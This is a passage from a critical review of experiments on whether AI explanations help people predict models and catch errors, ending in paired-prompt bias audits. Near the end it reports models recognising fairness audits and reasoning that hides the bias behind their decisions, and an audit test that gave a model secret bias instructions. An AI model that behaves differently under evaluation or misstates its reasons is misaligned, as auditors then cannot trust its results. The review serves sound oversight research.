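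### What people think of prompt-based explanations

In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that explains a language model's answer with attribution scores. The user decides how to divide the prompt into parts. The tool then removes parts at random, collects ten answers to each version and estimates Shapley values.

In an example from Boyle and colleagues, GPT-4o mini correctly advised against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare, because the customer won't eat raw meat. A developer first scored whole sentences, and the two containing these facts ranked highest. The developer then split the sentences into phrases, and the relevant phrases also scored highly. Boyle and colleagues say this confirmed the model's reasoning, but the scores show only that each phrase affected the answer. To check whether the model had combined the two facts, the developer could have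 added a cooked dish to the menu and run the prompt again.

Ten people who had never worked with attribution scores tried the tool. The four without machine learning experience found it harder to use than the other six (3.0 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale), but rated it higher for helping them understand the model (6.3 against 5.8). Four specialists then compared the participants' explanations with automatic ones from MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They chose the participants' explanations as the most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

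These are all opinions. People divide a text where the divisions make sense to them, so other people may prefer the result whether or not it is more faithful. The ratings of MExGen's highlights and of LLM Analyzer have the same limitation. None of these three studies ran a direct test, which would give some people the scores or edits, give others only the original answer, and have everyone predict the model's answers to new prompts.

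### Predicting answers from a model's own explanation

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth used changed questions only to test how well people could predict GPT-4's answers. The explanations were GPT-4's own prose. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to a changed question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

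Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The table shows accuracy by type of change, with 100 questions of each type.

| Change to the question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
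| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| A word such as "all" made weaker or stronger | 82% | 84% |

The overall gain is about 15 correct answers in 700. If all the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, so a gain of two points could easily be due to chance. The gains for individual types are even less certain, since the largest is six correct answers.

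The three language models were instructed to write questions whose answers would be easy to guess from the original answer. People still guessed the answers little better than chance, and the explanations did not improve their accuracy.

Participants did worse than a coin toss when the new question reversed an assumption in the original. One original question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that the Oscars differ from pins in shape and weight and that the game would damage the Oscars. The new question supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to match the pins' size, shape and weight. A reader could not tell from the explanation whether removing the first problem would change the answer.

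The participants' notes show how explanations helped or misled them. They did best when an explanation contained a rule that applied directly to the new question. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

Confidence rose much more than accuracy, but the design makes the cause of that rise uncertain. Everyone first answered without explanations, and the second phase seems to have repeated the same questions. People may feel surer the second time they answer a question, even with no new information. They may also improve with practice, so the fixed order could have inflated both increases. A comparison group that answered twice without explanations would have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations. The instructions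 also presented the text as an explanation of "the robot's reasoning" and encouraged people to quote it, which may have made it seem more trustworthy.

Hong and Roth ran a similar test with language models as judges, and the explanations appeared to help far more. With GPT-4's explanations, the stronger judge's accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points on average. Much of that gain came from guessing more often, because the judges, unlike the people, could decline to guess, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. On the questions it chose to answer, the same judge improved by only about 2.6 points, close to the figure for people. The judges made the same prediction as people only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human participants.

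Even language models do not always benefit from explanations. Karvonen and colleagues gave five models the explanations that two untrained Qwen models had written of their own everyday behaviors, and none of the five became better at predicting the effects of edits. Those behaviors were often odd or mistaken, and general knowledge helps less in predicting them than in predicting answers to factual questions.

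*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also examined explanations that a model wrote in prose, but for longer outputs. GPT-4 Turbo summarized news articles and answered medical questions from a Taiwanese health website. It explained each output, then wrote new articles or questions to which the explanation should still apply. Student annotators checked how many items in the explanation also appeared in the model's output for the new article or question.

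For summaries, the share was 81% when the model's explanation came before the summary and 89% when it came after. For medical suggestions, the figures were 51% and 59%. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that medical advice depends more on small details. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up more thoroughly, but tell someone who also mentions a new caffeine supplement to stop taking it.

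The researchers conclude that explanations help users predict summaries, which goes beyond what they measured. The students checked outputs rather than predicting them, and the study had no comparison condition without explanations. The researchers had also told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract, for example by saying that a summary should begin with the main event, which most readers would expect of any news summary. The medical result is a clearer warning, although GPT-4 Turbo made mistakes in 43% of the medical explanations when splitting them into items for checking.

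### Turning scores into prose

Attribution scores are hard for many people to read, so some systems have a language model describe them in sentences. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions help in *Quality Without Usefulness*. Their predictor, which was not a language model, forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from earlier weeks, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 described the Shapley values for 60 forecasts and then acted as the judges, with no human participants.

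The judges always had the data and the scores, and the researchers varied whether they also had the prose:

| Judge's task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast responds to a changed input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier forecasts, with or without prose | 36.4% | 40.5% |
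| Recognize a forecast based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant, but the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest benefit. In the task with a changed input, for example, the prose could have lowered the odds of a correct answer by a fifth, or it could have more than doubled them.

The second experiment also included descriptions of the wrong week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without prose, 3.95 with the right description and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase was significant for the right description (p = 0.002) and narrowly missed significance for the wrong one (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues infer that the presence of text raised confidence more than its content did. That is plausible, but the increases are small, and in the first experiment adding prose to the same data did not raise confidence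 significantly.

The last row is more worrying. The researchers had changed the earlier weeks' figures, making consumption too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, so the forecasts built on them were unreliable. The prose described the forecasts' scores as if nothing were wrong, and the judges noticed the problem half as often with it as without it. A description can therefore report the scores accurately and still make a bad forecast look normal. With sound data, the judges called the forecast reliable 95% of the time without prose and 98% with it, so the prose seems to have made them more likely to trust the forecast in both cases.

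The researchers suspect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent text. The low agreement between people and language models in Hong and Roth's study is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

### Learning from counterfactuals about simpler predictors

Experiments on simpler predictors have tested more directly what people learn from counterfactuals. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with help from a predictor that used ten facts about each house. One group received no explanation, and another received Shapley-based scores. A third received point counterfactuals, each a single set of changes that would lower the predicted price by 50,000 euros. The last group received interval counterfactuals, which gave ranges that would lower the price by that much, such as a living area between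 105 and 115 square meters.

When people saw the predictor's price and the explanation, only the interval group's estimates were significantly closer to the true prices than those of the group without explanations. Röber and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood the model better, and call intervals superior to the other explanations. But the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. People could also get closer to the true price just by copying the predictor, which tended to be more accurate than they were. The interval group relied on the predictor more in a later task, where people chose between its estimate and their own.

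In between, people took a better test of understanding, in which they saw 20 new houses and guessed both the true price and the price the predictor would give. None of the explanations significantly improved either guess. This comparison may slightly understate what explanations can do, because everyone saw the predictor's actual price after each guess, so even the group without explanations could learn from those examples.

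A prompt test gives the user more freedom than these participants had, because the user chooses what to change. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues examined whether control helps. They gave 64 students half an hour with an artificial classifier whose inputs were labeled only with letters, so the students couldn't rely on general knowledge. Everyone could request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group had fixed search settings, a second had settings that changed at random, and a third used sliders to choose which inputs the search favored or ignored.

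The students then identified the inputs that mattered, predicted the classifier's decisions on new cases and chose changes that would reverse a decision. Average scores did not differ significantly, at 7.7 out of 10 with both fixed and random settings and 7.4 with sliders. But students with fixed settings rated their own understanding at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for those with sliders, who also reported the most frustration and mental effort.

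Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people who see less of a system overestimate how well they understand it. The sliders may also have made students more aware of what they did not know. Every group saw counterfactuals, so the study cannot show how much anyone learned from them. It does suggest that more control over the search is not enough to improve understanding, at least in half an hour without guidance.

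Conversation might provide that guidance. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that explained the predictions of a separate heart disease risk model. The chatbot generated counterfactuals for factors patients can change, such as weight, and presented them as advice. The 34 participants, who had no technical knowledge of AI, used it to find the reasons for a patient's risk score, ways to lower the score and the effect of a particular change. Between 82% and 94% succeeded at each task.

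Those rates show that people could get answers from the chatbot, but not that they understood the predictor. The study also had no comparison group without the chatbot. The 14 participants with little experience of chatbots scored significantly lower on the tasks than the other 20 (p = 0.006). They also reported less understanding but slightly more trust, although neither difference was significant. Only 29% of the less experienced participants used the system's charts to check its recommendations, compared with 65% of the experienced ones.

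The chatbot's design can also hide faults in the predictor. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend filtering out counterfactuals that conflict with medical sense, such as one suggesting that an overweight young patient should exercise less. This is right for health advice, but if the predictor does give a lower risk for less exercise, the filter hides a fault that a doctor or an auditor would want to know about. People would then think the predictor is sounder than it is.

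### Mistaking a model's inputs for real-world causes

One participant praised the heart disease chatbot for suggesting "steps that you can actually take to help improve your heart's condition". Some of the steps may well have been good ones, but the counterfactuals only showed which changes would lower the predicted risk, not whether those changes would protect a patient's heart. An experiment on salaries shows how easily people overlook this difference.

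In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) told 93 people in Britain and Ireland about a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors. Some plausibly affect pay, such as having an advanced degree or choosing between the public and private sectors. Others seem irrelevant, such as owning an office plant or a smart watch. A few are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse.

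The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group was told nothing about AI. The prediction group was told that an AI system had used the nine factors to predict a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The explanation group also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The system was not a language model, and both it and its explanations were invented for the experiment.

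For each factor, everyone answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100:

1. Would they expect employees with this factor to have higher salaries?
2. How confident were they in that answer?
3. Would they recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of raising his salary?

The last question was meant to reveal beliefs about causes. It is reasonable to expect someone in a penthouse to earn more, but renting one won't raise Tom's pay.

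People who saw the counterfactuals recommended the factors more strongly than the control and prediction groups did (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), and those two groups did not differ from each other (p = 0.74). The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed what people would do, and not just because people thought the factors were better predictors. On the question about expected salaries, the explanation group's ratings were no higher than the prediction group's (p = 0.36).

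There was no effect for education and sector, which people already believed influenced pay, but there was a clear effect for the other seven factors taken together. The overall effect was small, with differences between the groups accounting for about 3% of the variation. Confidence was highest in the control group, so counterfactuals did not make people surer of their answers in this experiment.

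The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated these conditions and tested a warning. Half of each group read a note that correlation does not imply causation. For people who saw counterfactuals, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, and that explanations of their predictions describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. The participants saw a reminder of this before they answered.

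Without the note, counterfactuals again led to the strongest recommendations. With it, recommendations in the explanation group fell significantly (p = 0.01), to a level no different from that of people who saw only the prediction. The note had no significant effect on any other group or question. However, the prediction alone also raised recommendations this time, compared with hearing nothing about AI (p = 0.02), so some of the error may come from seeing the prediction, even without an explanation.

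The experiments do not show whether the counterfactual form itself caused the effect. People in the explanation group learned that each factor raised the prediction and was enough to change it, while the prediction group in the first experiment did not know how important each factor was. An attribution score that gave the same information might mislead people just as much. Although they tested neither case, Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as strong on unfamiliar subjects, where people have fewer prior beliefs to counter it, and perhaps weaker when a counterfactual changes several factors at once.

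The same error could occur with language models because the explanations have the same form. Suppose a user removes one symptom from a medical question and the chatbot stops recommending a visit to the doctor. The test shows that the recommendation depended on mentioning the symptom, but the user may conclude that the symptom makes the condition dangerous. Chatbots also give advice in causal language, which could make a causal conclusion feel more natural than it does with a bare salary prediction.

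There are also reasons the result might not carry over. Some edits have no obvious meaning outside the prompt. People are unlikely to think a television show becomes more popular when it moves to the top of a list, even if the model then chooses it more often. Language models have also learned from texts that discuss causes, so the detail that changes an answer will sometimes be a real cause. In those cases, a blanket warning about correlation could lead people to dismiss good advice.

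To test whether a warning helps, an experiment would need to show people the results of real edits to a chatbot's prompt, some involving true causes and some not, and then ask what they would do. A useful warning would make people less willing to act on the false causes without making them less willing to act on the true ones.

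## Experiments on whether people catch more errors

An explanation that improves oversight should change which answers people accept. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe how people can fail at this, either by following a system without noticing its errors (overreliance) or by relying on themselves and ignoring its correct recommendations.

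### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Three groups of people decide which answers to accept, with these invented results:

| Group | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 16 | 88 | 76 |
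| Informative explanation | 66 | 4 | 70 | 82 |

People who see the persuasive explanation accept more answers than people who see no explanation, and they also make more correct decisions, because most of the answers are right. But they catch only 4 of the 20 errors, compared with 10 for people without an explanation and 16 for people who see the informative one. People who see the informative explanation accept 70 answers in total, the same as people without an explanation, so a record of how often they followed the chatbot would show no benefit.

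Studies therefore need to report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. The gap between the two rates measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example, the gap is 25 percentage points without an explanation (75% minus 50%), 10 with the persuasive explanation and 62.5 with the informative one. It is zero for a person who accepts everything, and zero on average for a person who decides by tossing a coin.

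### Asking ChatGPT again

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants could send as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13. In the remaining case it did not answer. People agreed with 33 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was 6.15 out of 7 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.97 when they accepted a right one.

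Participants then tried the same questions again, this time with examples of follow-up prompts. They could ask for sources, ask ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong, or tell it to try again. In 44 of 47 cases, they gave the same final answer as before. The other three answers changed from wrong to right, and ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer in two of those cases. Confidence rose in 19 cases, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 20.

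Some people said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. But a model can also repeat a mistake, as Gemma did with the animation script. Seeing ChatGPT change its answer made people less sure. One participant asked whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded, and noticed that ChatGPT had changed the car's year from 2008 to 2006. After three more rounds of questions, the participant reached the right answer.

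Kim and colleagues present these counts only as context because the sample was small. The follow-up prompts were also poor tests of the answer, because the earlier answers were still in the conversation and telling a chatbot that it is wrong can make it change a right answer as well as a wrong one.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants did not know that half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers had prepared all the text with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

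| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Two of the gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the pilot study participants answered correctly. The wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones.

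When answers came without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points (p = 0.002) and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. Taken alone, the smaller increase could be due to chance. But across answers with and without sources, explanations raised average acceptance of wrong answers from about 73% to 80%, an increase that is harder to attribute to chance.

Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer came alone, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it came with an explanation. This matters for prompt testing because people are unlikely to edit a prompt and run it again if they are already satisfied with the answer.

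Sources worked better. When shown without an explanation, they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by about 6, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Those who opened one got the right answer in 37.0% of the cases where Theta was wrong, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links still accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, and they may have been more careful to begin with.

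Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). They also rated the contradictory explanations slightly lower as justifications (5.13 out of 7, compared with 5.59).

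This is encouraging, but seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. That is close to the 73% who accepted wrong answers without an explanation, so the contradictions seem to have canceled the explanation's persuasive effect without making people much more suspicious than if they had seen no explanation. The contradictions also arose by accident in three questions, which may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

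### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could not easily check the answer for themselves. They showed high school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different with the answer:

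| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer, written afterward | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning and the one-sided argument made people accept answers whether or not they were right, and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about as many wrong ones. The difference between their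 acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was therefore as large as with the two-sided arguments. The summaries also slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

The group that saw two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, which may matter most when errors have serious consequences. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 7.3-point difference from the group that saw nothing has a standard error of at least 7 points and could easily be due to chance.

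When people found the full reasoning helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The researchers point out that most of the answers with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, so people may have been right to be put off by it.

A second model wrote the arguments for and against each answer, with no evidence of how DeepSeek R1 had reached it. The argument against one correct answer to a calculus problem listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting to divide by two. Arguments like these may encourage people to think again, but a prompt edit that changes the answer would give them a more specific reason for doubt.

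A larger experiment found no benefit from one-sided explanations. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people judge whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The type of explanation affected how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03), and the researchers found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), even though participants could notice misleading explanations because they learned the correct answer after each of their 20 decisions.

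### Overriding a recommendation at work

Experiments with online volunteers leave open how people behave when a real decision depends on them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied 228 people who made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 entries should go forward in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons.

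Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to make the decision GPT-4 recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Judged against a separate, more thorough expert review, both groups with AI help made better choices than people working alone. The written reasons led screeners to follow the recommendations more often but did not further improve their choices.

GPT-4 recommended rejecting some entries that the experts rated highly. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in an interview for ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it 80% of the time in these cases, compared with 40% for those who also saw the reasons. He did not say how many decisions these percentages cover. If the sample was reasonably large, seeing the reasons made people half as likely to correct such errors.

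Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a more negative result from a newer version of the study: recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), suggests that the risk is greatest on matters of judgment. On these, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. Both experts and other screeners did this. On criteria that screeners could check against facts, the reasons made no significant difference.

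GPT-4's reasons were arguments for its recommendation, not evidence of what had produced it. Two studies of explanations that showed what a system relied on are more relevant to prompt tests, but their results conflict. In a field experiment on loans, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), some evaluators saw the main factors behind an algorithm's assessment. They did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than other evaluators did, but they were better at choosing when to disagree, because they could spot cases where the factors did not fit together.

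The other study used keywords from a text, much like attribution scores. An AI system read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and participants decided whether to override it. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" rather than words such as "research". The extra overrides were no more accurate. A system can rely on gender and still be right about a particular person, so a prompt test that exposes bias does not necessarily expose an error. Someone checking for discrimination would still want to know about the bias.

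The type of decision may also matter. DHInsights (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and laypeople assessed images of skin lesions with AI help. The study found that adding explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

### Showing people several answers

Seeing a chatbot give different answers to the same prompt might alert people to errors. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this in *One vs. Many* with language model passages, some of which contained errors. People who read inconsistent passages thought less of the AI's abilities but understood the information better. The improvement was greatest for people who read two passages.

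The result makes it more plausible that people can use disagreement between answers when they see it, although understanding a passage is different from rejecting a wrong answer. It also suggests that a long list of answers may work less well than a pair. Comparing two answers takes little effort, which may be an advantage over reading an explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes research suggesting that people make fewer mistakes from overreliance when the benefits of engaging with an explanation outweigh the effort.

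This, together with the effect of contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, is a reason to try showing users how an answer varies when the question is reworded, but none of these studies tested that. The contradictions in that experiment were inside a single explanation, so a careful reader could tell that something was wrong. When a reworded question gets a different answer, the user can tell only that at least one of the two answers is wrong, and may not know which.

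Their experiment also cannot show whether inconsistency makes people reject right answers, because none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. Rewording would often cause this problem, since it can change right answers too. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that rewording changes 8 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. A user who rejects every answer that changes will catch 8 errors but also lose 8 right answers. The other 12 errors will look more trustworthy than before, because the model gave the same answer to every version of the question.

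Editing the facts in a prompt could reveal some of these stable errors. For example, GPT-3.5 sometimes kept recommending an antibiotic that is unsafe late in pregnancy, even after the stage of pregnancy in the prompt was changed. A user would recognize the unchanged answer as an error only if they knew that the stage of pregnancy should matter.

### The missing trial

None of these experiments gave people the results of prompt edits and counted how many more errors they caught. A trial that did so would need four groups, all judging the same answers from a real model:

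1. People who see only the answer.
2. People who also see the model's own explanation, as chatbot users often do.
3. People who also see several answers to the unchanged prompt.
4. People who also see how the answer changed under several paraphrases and a few edits to the facts.

Comparing the fourth group with the first would show whether the edits help at all. Comparing it with the second would show whether they help more than an ordinary explanation, and comparing it with the third would show whether they add anything beyond asking again.

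The fourth group should see measured results without a written interpretation, because an interpretation may be compelling but partly wrong. Karvonen and colleagues expected this to be true of many interpretations their automated investigator wrote. The trial would also need questions with known answers, such as those Faghih and colleagues used to test paraphrases.

Each person could judge 16 answers, four of them wrong, without knowing how many are wrong. The main outcome would be the share of wrong answers that people accept. The study would also measure the share of right answers they accept, because people who rejected everything would reject all the wrong answers too. The researchers should decide in advance to report separately on wrong answers that change under rewording and wrong answers that don't, since the display could help people judge one kind but make them worse at judging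 the other. They should also draw the answers at random from a large set of questions. Picking cases in which an edit to the prompt had revealed the error would make the method look better than it is.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\times\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of wrong answers accepted in the two groups, *m* is the number of wrong answers each person sees, and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's judgments. The two *z* values set the risk of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real effect. The table assumes four wrong answers per person, a correlation of 0.2, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% false alarm rate divided among the three comparisons.

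| Wrong answers accepted | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% falls to 66% | 82 | 328 |
| 80% falls to 70% | 155 | 620 |
| 80% falls to 73% | 305 | 1,220 |
| 80% falls to 75% | 582 | 2,328 |

The effect in the first row is close to that of contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If only half of the wrong answers changed visibly under rewording, and people responded to those changes as they did to the contradictions, the average fall would be about 7 points. About 300 people per group therefore seems sensible. With 12 right answers per person, a study of that size would also measure, to within about 3 points, any difference between two groups in how often they accept right answers. Kim and colleagues paid participants $3.75 for eight questions. Paying 1,200 people twice that for 16 questions would cost about $9,000 before fees, which is modest.

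Even a well-run trial would probably overestimate how many errors people catch in daily life, because a quarter of the answers would be wrong and participants would know that their task was to judge them. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon concluding that motivating people to oversee an AI system can become harder and more expensive as the system gets more reliable. The fourth group would also be given its edits, whereas ordinary users have to suspect a problem first and then think of an edit that would reveal it. A fifth group that chose its own edits would therefore be worth adding, even though it would require 300 more people.

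## Paired-prompt audits and the legal right to an explanation

A job applicant who sees only one decision cannot tell whether a hiring system treats men and women differently. An auditor can find out by sending the system many pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect and comparing the answers. Economists have used this method since before language models existed, sending employers fictitious applications that were alike except for the applicant's name and counting the replies.

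### How an audit works

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, audited seven models that decided on job interviews, loans and university admissions. Their automated audit works like this:

1. **Choose an attribute.** A language model reads 30 applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision, such as gender, religion or a formal writing style.
2. **Build the pairs.** A model writes two versions of each application, one that emphasizes the attribute and one that removes it. Another model looks for unintended differences between them, a check that eliminated 42% of the suggested attributes.
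3. **Collect answers.** The model under study decides on both versions of hundreds or thousands of applications.
4. **Estimate the average effect.** This is the acceptance rate with the attribute minus the rate without it. A statistical test checks whether chance could explain the difference.
5. **Check the stated reasons.** Where the two decisions differ, another model checks whether the written reasoning cites the attribute. The audit reports an influence as unstated if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of these cases.

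Each model answered each version only once, so the large sample came from many applications, not from repeated answers to one. That sample is enough to estimate an average, but not to establish what a particular applicant's result depended on.

In hiring, five of the seven models favored women and five favored applicants whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. In lending, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. In one pair with identical finances, it reasoned that the applicant's debts were disqualifying in one version and outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. When the decision differed between versions, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion.

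To test the audit, the researchers gave a Gemma model secret instructions to favor or disfavor certain applicants. The audit caught 34 of the 40 biases. It is less suited to catching false reassurance, because it counts an attribute as cited even when the model's reasoning dismisses it as "not a factor". Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. A reader could take such a dismissal as evidence of fairness even if the background had changed the decision.

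### Changed names in job applications

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested how 14 models decide whether to call applicants for a phone interview. It used 6,006 real job postings and, for each model, 24,024 pairs of invented applicants who differed only in whether their name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose to call applicants with White names 2.12 points more often. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favored White names and nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

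The test behind these results uses only the pairs in which the decisions differ. If *b* pairs favor one group and *c* favor the other, it computes

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

GPT-3.5 called only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. McNemar's test gives a statistic of about 186 for these counts, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Random changes in the model's decisions would favor each group about equally often, so they tend to cancel out.

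Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less difference between demographic groups in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Hiring decisions for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect on the same measure.

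Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can usually recognize an obvious audit. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterward what such a request was for, the models described a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The figure fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. But the ties do make a side-by-side test of identical applications uninformative. Auditors can instead vary the candidates' quality and balance it across groups, or present one application at a time.

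The three audits used different models, applications and instructions, so comparing them cannot show why their results differ. Evidence from India is similarly mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing names that suggested gender, caste or region in interview transcripts had no significant effect. A company that relies on an audit should therefore repeat it whenever the model or its instructions change.

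### Changed tone, identity and opinion

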